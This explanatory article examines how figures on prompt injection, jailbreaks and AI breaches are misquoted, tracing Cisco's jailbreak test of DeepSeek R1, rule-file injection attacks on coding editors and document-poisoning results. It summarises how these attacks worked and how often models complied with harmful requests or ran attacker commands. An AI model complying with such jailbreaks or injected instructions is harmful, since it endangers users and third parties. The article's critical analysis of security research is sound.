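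Check Point Research offers another explanation without applying it to the statistic. As companies adopted AI agents, the prompts grew to include whole web pages and documents, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain something suspicious. If long prompts became several times longer on average, the share that the detector flags could rise several times over even if the number of injections per page stayed the same. The companies' exposure would still have grown, since their agents would be reading more, but attackers might not have changed their behaviour.

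Check Point Research's report says that the rise in long malicious prompts is "consistent with" indirect injection becoming a practical threat, because long prompts often include outside content. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), the page that promotes the report, makes the stronger claim that "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". The product flagged long malicious prompts, but the published figures don't show how many were indirect injections. Some could have been long jailbreaks that users pasted into a chatbot.

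As evidence, the report cites the web study's scan of 1.2 billion addresses, which it says found roughly 15,300 injections. This repeats the mismatched pair of figures in the paper's abstract. The report mentions that marketers and publishers wrote some of the prompts, but it omits the success rates.

### Flaws that researchers report for a reward

HackerOne runs programmes in which companies pay outside researchers to find security flaws. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) found that valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in the year to June 2025, to 6.4 times their previous number. The chart showing this rise gives percentages for ten types of AI flaw but not the number of reports.

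More people were looking for these flaws, and in more places. HackerOne (2025) reported in the accompanying press release that the number of programmes with AI in scope rose by 270% to 1,121, which implies about 300 a year earlier. In HackerOne's surveys, the share of researchers who focus on AI rose from 9% to 19%. Total rewards for valid AI reports rose by 339%, faster than the number of reports, so the average reward increased by about 40%.

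Increased searching could account for the entire 540% rise in prompt injection reports, with no change in how vulnerable the products are. There were 3.7 times as many programmes and 6.4 times as many reports, so the number of reports per programme rose by about 70%. The share of researchers who test AI also grew, by a factor of 2.1. If reports grow in proportion to both the number of programmes and this share, HackerOne should have expected about 3.7 × 2.1 = 7.8 times as many, which is more than it received. This estimate is rough because reports don't rise in exact proportion to searching, and several researchers may find the same flaw.

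The number of programmes is also an imperfect denominator. The press release says that all 1,121 included AI in scope, but the report's definition also covers programmes that merely received a valid AI report, as Williams notes in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*. An increase in reports would therefore in itself raise the number of programmes, so the calculation could understate the rise in reports per programme.

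HackerOne has good evidence that companies receive fewer vulnerability reports when they pay less for them. It examined 68 cases in which a company cut its rewards by at least 20%, and compared the 12 weeks before with the 12 weeks after. Valid reports fell by 22% on average, and reports of critical flaws fell by half. Safer software is unlikely to explain so large a drop in three months.

In the next edition, HackerOne (2026) says that valid AI reports grew by 222% over two years. The previous edition had reported 210% growth in the first of those years, so growth seems to have slowed to about 4% in the second, less than the 9% growth in valid reports of all kinds. This assumes that both editions start from the same number and count AI flaws in the same way, which they may not.

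HackerOne's page for the new edition of its report gives no figure for prompt injection, but highlights a 557% rise in system prompt leakage. The 2025 chart had no separate category for leakage, so HackerOne may now count as leakage some flaws it would previously have counted as prompt injection. The 2025 report attributes a fall in one older type of flaw to a change of labels.

The 540% figure has stayed in use regardless. HackerOne (2026) launched a testing product in March with the headline "AI Vulnerabilities Surge 540%", although AI vulnerabilities as a whole had risen by 210%. HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* calls the reports "prompt injection attacks", but most readers would not think of a paid researcher finding a flaw and telling the company about it as an attack.

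### Growth without a base: the 340% claim

A percentage increase without a starting number gives no idea of scale. HackerOne's 540% could mean a rise from 5 reports to 32 or from 500 to 3,200. The smaller rise might be the work of one keen researcher. A company with a new product also tends to report large percentage growth, because it starts from almost nothing and gains customers every month.

Percentage increases are also easy to confuse with multiples. Check Point's fivefold rise is a 400% increase, so it is larger than a 340% increase, which brings the total to 4.4 times the original number. A writer who turns "up 340%" into "3.4 times as many" understates the new total by almost a quarter.

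The 340% figure appears in Astra Bastion's *State of AI Security 2026* (2026), whose download page lists a "340% increase in prompt injection attacks" as its first key finding. The page doesn't identify the two periods being compared or give the number of attacks in either. It gives the number of AI security incidents analysed in the report as more than 10,000, but not how many were prompt injections, who recorded the incidents or whether the same organisations did so in both periods.

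One possible origin is HackerOne's 339% rise in rewards for AI flaws. HackerOne published that number first, and it appears near the prompt injection figures in its report. SonnyLabs lists both on a page of "attack statistics" and correctly describes the 339% as a rise in rewards. A writer using a page like that could round the number up and present it as a rise in attacks.

This is only a guess. Growth figures of a few hundred percent are common in this field, and Astra Bastion presents the 340% as a result of its own analysis. The next step is to read the methodology chapter listed in the report's table of contents. Including the company's name in a search helps distinguish the report from Cisco's, which has almost the same title.

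The 340% figure can't support any statement about how common prompt injection is until someone finds the two numbers behind it. Even a fully documented rise would only show a change. If attacks rose from one in a million prompts to 4.4 in a million, a 340% increase, most companies could still reasonably spend their money on something else.

### Organisations that an attack has harmed

For a manager, the most relevant number would be the share of organisations that suffer harm from prompt injection each year. The closest figures come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study. They are easy to misread because several are percentages of a subgroup of the organisations studied, not of all of them.

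IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had experienced breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls (limits on who and what can use an AI system). According to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*, the study covered 600 organisations, all of which had already suffered a data breach. So about 78 organisations had an AI breach, and about 76 of those lacked the controls.

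IBM's 13% figure covers only organisations that had a data breach, and leaving out that condition makes AI breaches look far more common than they are. Suppose 500 of a country's 10,000 companies have a data breach in a given year. If 13% of those breaches involve AI, 65 companies are affected, which is 0.65% of all companies. HackerOne's 2025 report left out the condition when it wrote that "13% of organizations reported an AI-related security incident". IBM's own headline leaves it out too.

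Of the 78 organisations that had an AI breach, 76 (97%) lacked AI access controls. "97% of organisations lack AI access controls" leaves out the breach condition and so makes a claim about the whole sample. PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches* quotes IBM stating the condition correctly, but its headline gives the figure as a share of breaches rather than organisations.

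Even when quoted correctly, the 97% doesn't show that missing controls caused the breaches. Showing that would require knowing what share of organisations without an AI breach also lacked the controls. If it were 95%, the 97% would be unremarkable, but if it were only 40%, the difference would be strong evidence that the controls help.

The 2026 edition has higher numbers. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of 602 breached organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, but its press release doesn't give the exact share. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* and Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, both report that 92% of these organisations lacked proper AI access controls.

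| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied, all with a data breach | 600 | 602 |
| Had a breach of AI models or applications | 13%, or about 78 | Over 20%, or at least 121 |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97%, or about 76 | 92%, or at least 111 |
| Had both, as a share of all those studied | About 13% | At least 18% |

The number of organisations with both problems rose by nearly half, even though the percentage fell from 97% to 92%. The rise from 13% to over 20% is too large to be chance if the two samples are comparable. It could still reflect wider use of AI, since an organisation without an AI system can't have a breach of one.

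Some reports on the new edition have also presented figures for a subset as figures for the whole. IBM found that breaches in which attackers used AI cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* gives $6 million as the average for all breaches, which is about 20% too high.

IBM's headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", also covers only a subset of breaches. According to FM magazine, malicious attacks made up 55% of breaches, so AI-enabled ones were about 14% of the total. These mostly involved deepfakes and malware that attackers made with AI, so they have little to do with attacks on AI systems. IBM reports that the AI-enabled share rose 56%, so if it is now 25%, it was about 16% before.

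IBM's press release doesn't give the number of AI breaches that involved prompt injection. It lists the most common causes as compromised APIs (the connections between programs), applications or plug-ins, at 27%, and badly configured cloud services, also at 27%. Some attackers may have used prompt injection to get through a plug-in, but a breach through a plug-in with a stolen password would be counted in the same category. The count of 121 or more organisations therefore covers AI breaches of every kind, and prompt injection could have harmed most of them or almost none.

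## How figures change in news reports, official documents and research papers

IBM's own headline left out the condition on its 13% figure. Most figures are repeated by more than one writer. The easiest way to see what each writer changes is to start from a test with a published method and follow its result from one document to the next.

On 31 January 2025, Cisco published a jailbreak test of DeepSeek R1, a model from a Chinese start-up that had been in the news all week. The attack worked on all 50 requests that Cisco tried, and within days several news outlets had reported the "100% attack success rate".

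### What Cisco measured

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard list of 400 harmful behaviours, such as helping with cybercrime or writing misinformation. An algorithm searched for a jailbreak for each request, and the success rate is the share of requests for which it found one. Software checked the replies for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The researchers set the models to reply with as little randomness as possible so that others could reproduce the results. The test cost less than $50.

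Cisco doesn't say how many wordings the algorithm tried for each request, but it compares the algorithm with its earlier Tree of Attack with Pruning, a tree search like Franco's. The 100% is therefore probably closer to a best-of-K rate than to a one-shot rate, and R1 may have refused many times before it complied.

Cisco also tested five other models. The algorithm found jailbreaks for 96% of the requests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 36% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview. (With 50 requests, every score has to be a multiple of 2%, which is a quick way to catch a miscopied number.)

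Cisco's own commentary already goes further than the test by suggesting that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The researchers compared finished models from different companies, so they couldn't separate the effect of the training method from that of other differences. Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1, although it isn't a reasoning model and came from one of the richest companies in the industry. Cisco also sells a product that protects AI applications, and recommends third-party protection in the same post.

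### What reporters kept and changed

Five news accounts reported the 100% attack success rate correctly: Dyos's (2025) *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, in Fortune; SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*; Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*; Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, in Futurism; and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

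| Account | The 50 requests | Automated attack | Scores of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyos (Fortune) | 50 "common" jailbreak prompts | Omitted | o1-preview 26% |
| SecurityWeek | 50 prompts from HarmBench | Included | o1 26%, the rest between 36% and 96% |
| Gizmodo | 50 attacks, drawn at random from HarmBench | Omitted | Llama 96%, o1 about a quarter |
| Tangermann (Futurism) | 50 random prompts from HarmBench | Omitted | Llama 96%, o1-preview 26% |
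| Capacity Media | Number omitted | Mentioned in passing | o1 26%, Claude 36% |

Fortune added the word "common". The harmful requests came from HarmBench and the algorithm found ways to get them past the model, so nothing in Cisco's account suggests that the attacks were common. A Fortune reader would picture 50 well-known tricks that all worked. That would be a worse result for DeepSeek than the real one, because anyone with a search engine could repeat it.

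Dyos also wrote that R1 had provided recipes for chemicals and instructions for cybercrime. Cisco lists the categories of request but prints none of the replies, and a reader commenting on its post asked for a few harmless examples. Cisco describes a success as "an affirmative answer", so a lenient judge could have counted a reply whose recipe would not have worked.

Gizmodo reported that R1 fell for "all 50 attempts", and SecurityWeek reported that all the jailbreak attempts succeeded. But Cisco's 100% figure is the share of requests for which the algorithm eventually succeeded, however many attempts each one took. If the algorithm needed ten attempts for each request, 90% of the attempts failed.

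The accounts differ most in which scores they compared with DeepSeek's. Fortune put DeepSeek's 100% next to 26%, and its readers would probably conclude that DeepSeek was uniquely bad. Gizmodo and Futurism also reported that an American model had scored 96%. SecurityWeek gave a range that included the 96% but didn't say which model scored it, and Capacity Media gave only the two lowest scores, which were furthest from DeepSeek's.

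Some of the outlets' errors came from Cisco. Three of the five outlets wrote "o1". OpenAI released o1 and o1-preview separately, but Cisco names o1-preview in its method and o1 in its results. Small details can also show which part of a document a reporter used. Cisco mentions six categories of harm in its summary and seven in its description of HarmBench. Gizmodo reported six and SecurityWeek reported seven. SecurityWeek was also the only one of the five outlets to say that an algorithm did the jailbreaking.

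Cisco's guess about training also became firmer. SecurityWeek quoted the sentence with "may have" intact, but Capacity Media wrote that Cisco's researchers "argue" that the small training budget has affected the model's safety.

"Security" can also mean different things. After reporting the jailbreak results, Tangermann described an unprotected DeepSeek database that the security company Wiz had found. An open database endangers DeepSeek's own users, while a model that answers harmful requests mostly endangers other people. A reader commenting on Cisco's post concluded that people who had switched to DeepSeek were "now probably data-exploited by malicious hackers", which the test didn't examine.

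### How much 50 requests can show

R1 complied with 50 requests and Llama 3.1 with 48. A different random draw from the same list could have given slightly different scores, and a confidence interval shows how different. The intervals below come from the exact binomial method. For R1, the lower end is 92.9%, the true success rate at which 50 successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time (0.929^50 is about 0.025).

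| Model | Requests that worked | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 50 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

A model that sometimes refuses can still produce a 100% attack success rate. If R1 would have resisted the attack on 26 of HarmBench's 400 requests, a random sample of 50 would miss all 26 about one time in 36.

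The test does not establish that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.1. Assuming that Cisco used the same 50 requests for every model, the results for R1 and Llama 3.1 differed on only two requests. If the models were equally easy to jailbreak, both of those requests would favour the same model half the time by chance. Gizmodo's description of R1 as the "least secure mainstream LLM" to take this kind of test is therefore based on a difference that chance could easily produce.

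R1 and o1-preview differed on 37 requests, and R1 complied with all 37. A split that lopsided would occur by chance far less than once in a billion tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 18 requests and o1-preview with 13, a gap too small to show which was safer.

These intervals cover only sampling error. They don't account for mistakes in judging the replies, or for the chance that another algorithm would exploit o1-preview's weaknesses better. They also apply only to HarmBench's requests, not to those real users make.

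### What US government testers found later

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, published an evaluation of DeepSeek models (NIST, 2025). When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update of R1, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models used for comparison. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models in the evaluation.

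This supports Cisco's finding that R1 was easy to jailbreak, and it comes from a tester that doesn't sell security products. But CAISI has interests of its own. It is a US government body comparing Chinese products with American ones, and in the same release it reports how often DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. Still, a gap of 94% to 8% is hard to produce just by choosing a favorable counting method.

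The two tests give very different impressions of American models. CAISI's 8% is well below even the lowest American score in Cisco's test, 26%, and Llama scored 96%. Both sets of results may be right. Cisco's algorithm searched for a jailbreak for each request, while CAISI applied a known technique, and the American models weren't necessarily the same ones. A writer who took DeepSeek's 100% from Cisco and the American 8% from CAISI would be quoting two accurate figures and making a comparison that neither team made. ("Common" jailbreak prompts, Fortune's description of Cisco's test, would have suited CAISI's much better.)

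CAISI also tested agent hijacking, its name for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models were again more vulnerable than leading American ones. But vulnerability can differ from one Chinese model to the next. NIST later reported that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, appeared potentially more robust against both jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. Its safeguards still blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models' safeguards did.

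DeepSeek has released newer models since R1, but the January 2025 result is still easy to find. FAR.AI's figure of 98 to 100% is for a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which different attackers tested in 2026. The sentence "DeepSeek fails 100% of safety tests" could come from either study.

### The paper that linked 80% of ransomware to AI

Researchers sometimes drop a condition from a figure before any journalist sees the figure. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. It came from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, which employed two of the four authors. The paper concerns attackers' use of AI, not attacks on AI systems, but its figure changed in a familiar way.

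The finding appears in at least three strengths:

- In the results, 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, are "linked to AI-enabled Threat Actors".
- In the summary, "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".
- In the subtitle, 80% of ransomware attacks are "AI-Driven".

The results table lists eight criminal groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272. So Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by those eight groups and none by anyone else. By this method, all of a group's attacks would count as AI-driven if one member had once used a chatbot to edit an email.

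The evidence that the groups used AI also looks thin. The table has one footnote for each group, and only two of the eight sources have AI in their titles. One is a warning that a group called Akira was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the team used it to classify 314 attacks from 2023 and 2024. The other is a Check Point study of FunkSec, which carried out 74 attacks.

| Groups whose attacks count as AI-driven | Attacks | Share of 2,811 |
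|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| All except LockBit, the largest | 1,457 | 51.8% |
| Akira and FunkSec | 388 | 13.8% |
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |

A title is a rough guide to what a source contains, so the last two rows aren't better estimates. They show that the answer depends almost entirely on who counts as a user of AI rather than on the 2,811 attacks.

*When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), published on the trade site SecureWorld in September 2025, reported that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and added that the statistic "isn't theoretical". This is a much stronger claim than the results table supports, but hardly stronger than the subtitle.

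The security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins then publicly criticised the paper. Beaumont's main argument, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, was that companies that respond to break-ins keep finding the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, as TechRadar reported in *Well, that is awkward*. It gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Techzine also cites Google's AI Overview as evidence against the 80% figure, but this is weak evidence because the tool summarises web pages and may only have been repeating the critics.

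### Where exaggeration begins

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers they described and the 668 news stories that followed. A third of the releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

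This doesn't prove that press releases cause exaggerated news. Journalists may be tempted to overstate the same findings as press officers, whatever the release contains. The study is also about British universities in 2011, and a security vendor's blog post has a more direct commercial purpose than a university's press release.

Still, the AI cases look similar. The confusion over o1 and the theory about cheap training came from Cisco, and "AI-Driven" came from MIT Sloan's paper. HackerOne and Check Point put their strongest wording in their own headlines. Fortune's "common" is a counterexample, since it has no basis in Cisco's post. These cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often reporters or press offices are to blame. But an exaggeration in the news may come from the original announcement, which is worth checking before blaming the journalist.

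### Official documents and missing sources

An official document can cite false sources, though readers tend to trust it because they assume that somebody checked it. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, noticed passages that seemed odd in two reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published in October and November 2025. They clicked on the links in the footnotes, and many didn't work. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* reports, citing Der Spiegel, that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the documents were wrong. The researchers found strong signs that an AI model had made up the false sources.

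ENISA later issued a revised version that corrected some of the links, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. Scroll.in reports that ENISA admitted the problem.

Descriptions of this case vary in strength too. CISAC refers to "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous references", which could include ordinary mistakes. Scroll.in says AI-hallucinated sources "riddled" both reports. The count covers only one report, in which about one footnote in 19 was incorrect, and some of those footnotes may refer to real documents that have moved.

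If a figure has a wrong footnote in an ENISA report, the next writer to use it will probably cite ENISA, a reputable organisation. A reader who checks that citation will find the figure in the report and may not check further.

Other institutions have had worse problems with citations. According to CISAC, South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy after reporters found problems with at least six of its 67 academic citations. The consulting firm Ernst & Young withdrew a cybersecurity report after a review by GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text. According to it-daily's *AI scandal at Ernst & Young*, GPTZero found that more than 70% of the references were "either incorrect or entirely fabricated". The article's introduction says that AI fabricated 70% of them, omitting that some may have been only incorrect.

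References to documents that don't exist are still rare, but their growth is alarming. The Dutch magazine De Groene Amsterdammer and Utrecht University examined more than 136,000 academic articles by researchers in the Netherlands. Delta's *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly* reports that the share containing such a reference rose from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200 in 2026. Someone tracing a figure is much more likely to find that the cited document exists but doesn't support the figure.

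Official warnings can also omit the sources of their claims. In April 2026, the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that serves American state and local governments, announced a report on prompt injection. The press release, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), cites "recent research" showing that the attacks often require little skill, but doesn't name the research. It contains no percentages, and reporters would have to open the full report to check the claim.

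An institution's name can also lend authority to work that it hasn't reviewed. The Cloud Security Alliance hosts research notes written by AI, which carry a statement that they haven't had the alliance's official review. If a writer credits a figure from one of these notes only to "the Cloud Security Alliance", readers won't know that the note was written by AI and wasn't officially reviewed.

### The claim that injection succeeds 50% to 84% of the time

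Vectra AI, whose guide has the most detailed version of the 73% claim, also puts the success rate of prompt injection at 50% to 84%, "depending on system configuration and the number of attempts". Cankurt gives the same range and credits "MDPI Information Journal 2025". MDPI publishes the academic journal *Information*.

*Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems* (Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues, 2026), a review in that journal, is probably the article that Cankurt means, but it doesn't contain the range. The review came out in January 2026, after a preprint in November 2025, which could explain the year in the credit. The authors changed the text between the two versions, reporting 142 primary sources in the preprint (Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues, 2025) and 45 in the journal. An early draft could have contained the range, or Cankurt may have meant another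 article.

Further down, Vectra AI's guide gives an attack success rate of 66.9% to 84.1% for AI agents that act without asking for permission. It credits "a meta-analysis of 78 studies", which would be a statistical combination of their results. But the figures match those in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a single experiment on coding editors, which are AI programs that write software and can run commands on a developer's computer.

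The researchers wrote 314 attacks and put them in rule files, which tell an editor how to work on a project. They then gave the editor an ordinary programming task and recorded the commands it ran. They repeated this in five codebases with an editor called Cursor, in its Auto Mode. The success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%, depending on the codebase.

The 84% is the highest of five results for one product. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a later article about the same set of attacks, gives a range of 41% to 84%. The lower end probably comes from other editors or models that the researchers also tested. Anyone who quotes 66.9% as the minimum is therefore using figures from the product on which the attacks worked unusually well, most likely without knowing it.

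Figures can also be ambiguous in the original paper. *Your AI, My Shell* reports that in one codebase, 89% of the attacks got the editor to run commands and 83.4% "of these executions" were successful attacks. Taken literally, that means 74% of the attacks succeeded (0.89 × 0.834). But 83.4% could instead be the share of all 314 attacks, in which case "of these executions" is a mistake.

The "78 studies" may refer to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of research on the same kind of product. The survey warns that its findings may be out of date by publication and that existing benchmarks may not reflect real attackers. Neither warning appears alongside the range on the pages that repeat it.

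The 50% could come from a different source. Vectra AI also repeats the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that attackers who make several attempts succeed about half the time, and "the number of attempts" in its wording would fit that finding. If so, somebody combined the result of repeated attempts on some systems with the highest score from an experiment on a coding editor, and presented them as one range. This is only a guess, but no single study has turned up with both numbers.

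| Who gives the figure | What it describes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| *Your AI, My Shell* | 66.9% to 84.1% across five codebases in one editor | Own experiment |
| Vectra AI | 66.9% to 84.1% for agents that act automatically | "A meta-analysis of 78 studies" |
| Vectra AI | 84% for the same agents | "The MDPI meta-analysis" |
| Vectra AI | 50% to 84% for prompt injection in general | None |
| Cankurt | 50% to 84%, "depending on model configuration" | "MDPI Information Journal 2025" |
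| The Coders Blog | 50% to 84% for "basic injections" | "Controlled studies" |

The last row comes from The Coders Blog's *Prompt injection when user input becomes your AI's worst enemy*. The word "basic" makes the figure sound more frightening because it implies that skilled attackers would do even better. Nothing in the coding experiment suggests that its attacks were basic. The attacks were in files whose instructions the editor is supposed to follow, which gives an attacker a much stronger position than a comment on a web page would.

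### Citations of citations

A journal article can make a figure harder to trace even when its references are real. In their review, Gulyamov and colleagues report that five planted documents among millions can manipulate an AI system's answers 90% of the time. They mostly credit this figure to a blog post from Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, although they also list the original study, PoisonedRAG. A guide from the vendor Vectra AI credits PoisonedRAG directly, so the figure is easier to check there than in the peer-reviewed article.

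Some of the review's other references don't seem to match the sentences they're attached to. For a trick that got ChatGPT to reveal Windows product keys during a guessing game, the review cites a news report from July 2025 and two academic papers on jailbreaking from 2024 or earlier. The papers can't describe the trick unless it was at least a year old when the news report came out. Comparing the dates of sources, which showed that the 73% figure didn't originate with Cisco, also works for journal articles.

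The review also lists an attack on an industrial control system among its "real-world exploits" and says it damaged equipment. The cited source is titled "SCADA Attack Demonstration" (SCADA systems control machinery such as pumps). A demonstration can be a good warning, but anyone counting real incidents should check what happened before including it.

A phrase like "14 months ago" can make an old finding look new when someone copies it later, while a date such as "January 2024" stays correct. In a review published in January 2026, Gulyamov and colleagues write that someone told Anthropic about a flaw "over 14 months ago". They cite a 2025 blog post there, so the 14 months probably ran up to the post's publication, not the review's.

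A figure can lose its source and its qualifications as it is repeated. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is a Prompt Injection Attack?* reports the security vendor's own test of three kinds of attack (guardrail bypass, information leakage and goal hijacking), in which some techniques succeeded more than 50% of the time. Artmotion's *What is a prompt injection attack?* lists the same three kinds in the same order, credits "a recent study" and adds that the rate reached 88% in some instances. Splunk's *What Is Prompt Injection?* says prompt injection "had an 88% success rate in specific tests". If, as seems likely, all three pages describe the same test, the second omits that a security vendor ran it, and the third presents the highest score for a single technique as the success rate of prompt injection. Pillar's 90% leak rate lost its condition in a similar way.

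In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped this process for the claim that a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease also damages the muscles of people with a rare muscle disorder. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the claim, with 675 citations between them. These citations formed 220,553 chains supporting the claim.

The number of citation chains grows much faster than the amount of evidence. Suppose three reviews cite one experiment, three guides each cite all three reviews, and three news articles each cite all three guides. There are then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 chains from the news articles back to the same experiment.

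Greenberg identified several distortions that built up the claim's authority. One was amplification, in which papers repeat a claim but have no data of their own. The pages that give the 50% to 84% range do this. In another, citation alone turned a hypothesis into a fact. Something close to this happened when a warning about Akira's future attacks became evidence about its past ones. Greenberg also found that authors neglected papers that weakened the claim. Check Point Research did something similar when it quoted the number of injections on the web but left out the finding that models rarely followed them.

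## How the figures affect judgements of risk

The citation chains Greenberg studied made a claim look better established than it was. It is harder to show whether repeated figures about AI also change what security professionals believe, because that requires measuring their opinions and comparing them with a record of what has gone wrong. OWASP did something close to this for the August 2026 edition of its Top 10 risks for applications built on language models.

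### The vote and the incident record

Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, OWASP also gathered 7,714 records from public databases, and its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for a quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they didn't want one noisy year of data to override it.

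Prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth in the incident record, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). RockCyber is the firm of Rock Lambros, who led the project with Steve Wilson. The two measures agreed much better on some other risks:

| Risk | Vote compared with incidents | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
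| Prompt injection | First in the vote, twelfth in incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Full agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (an AI system has more access or freedom than it needs) | Close agreement | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top in incidents | 9 | 7 |

OWASP can't have averaged the places, because prompt injection would then have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, behind sensitive information disclosure, which would have scored 2 if it came second on both measures. OWASP presumably combined scores instead, and injection's lead in the vote was too large for the incidents to close. Invicti explains the first place differently, saying that good defences keep the number of recorded injections low. But if the weighting determined every place, as the leaders told readers, that argument wasn't part of the calculation.

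The number of voters is unclear. OWASP (2026) credits the list to "hundreds of AI security experts", while Lambros describes the expert side of the comparison as a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. Both could be right if hundreds of people helped write the list and only 29 answered the survey. If those 29 also cast all the votes, each had about 690 times as much influence on the ranking as one incident (75% ÷ 29, against 25% ÷ 6,639).

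OWASP's download page gives neither the number of voters nor prompt injection's two rankings, so anyone quoting them would need to check the full document. The twelfth-place ranking is consistent with Infosecurity Magazine's report, citing that document, that prompt injection would miss the top ten based on incidents alone.

### What a kappa of 0.20 can show

Lambros reports the agreement between the vote and the incidents as a Cohen's kappa of 0.20. Kappa measures how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance:

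kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa compares categories, so OWASP must have sorted its rankings into groups, though Lambros's post doesn't explain how. Suppose 20 candidate risks were split into ten "high" and ten "low", once by votes and once by incident records. The two groupings would agree on ten risks by chance, on average. A kappa of 0.20 would mean that they agreed on 12, since (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. It would therefore be wrong to report the kappa as "experts and evidence agree only 20% of the time", because in this example they agree 60% of the time.

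The 90% confidence interval for the kappa runs from −0.16 to 0.57. In the example, that would mean agreement on about eight to 16 risks. Lambros concludes that the data can't rule out either chance-level or moderate agreement. The more usual 95% interval would be wider, at roughly −0.23 to 0.64.

The interval Lambros reports is wide despite the 6,639 incidents, probably because kappa compares risks, and there are few of them. Twenty risks in two equal groups would produce an interval almost exactly as wide, and collecting a million more incidents wouldn't narrow it much. The small number of voters may also contribute to the width.

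Even a precise kappa wouldn't show whether the voters or the databases were closer to the truth, and a high one might only mean that the voters had read the databases. Kappa also summarises the whole list, so it is little help in judging any one risk. In its simplest form, it counts a risk that narrowly changes groups as just as large a disagreement as prompt injection's fall from first to twelfth.

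### Why practitioners and databases might disagree

Lambros's main explanation is that the databases were built to count software flaws. Most of the records come from catalogues such as CVE, where an entry identifies a flaw in a particular product and version. A prompt injection often has no faulty version or patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken.

Security researchers have complained about such counts for years. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, criticised a news story about a "surge" in SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The story relied on data from CVE, whose managers say it doesn't cover every disclosed flaw.

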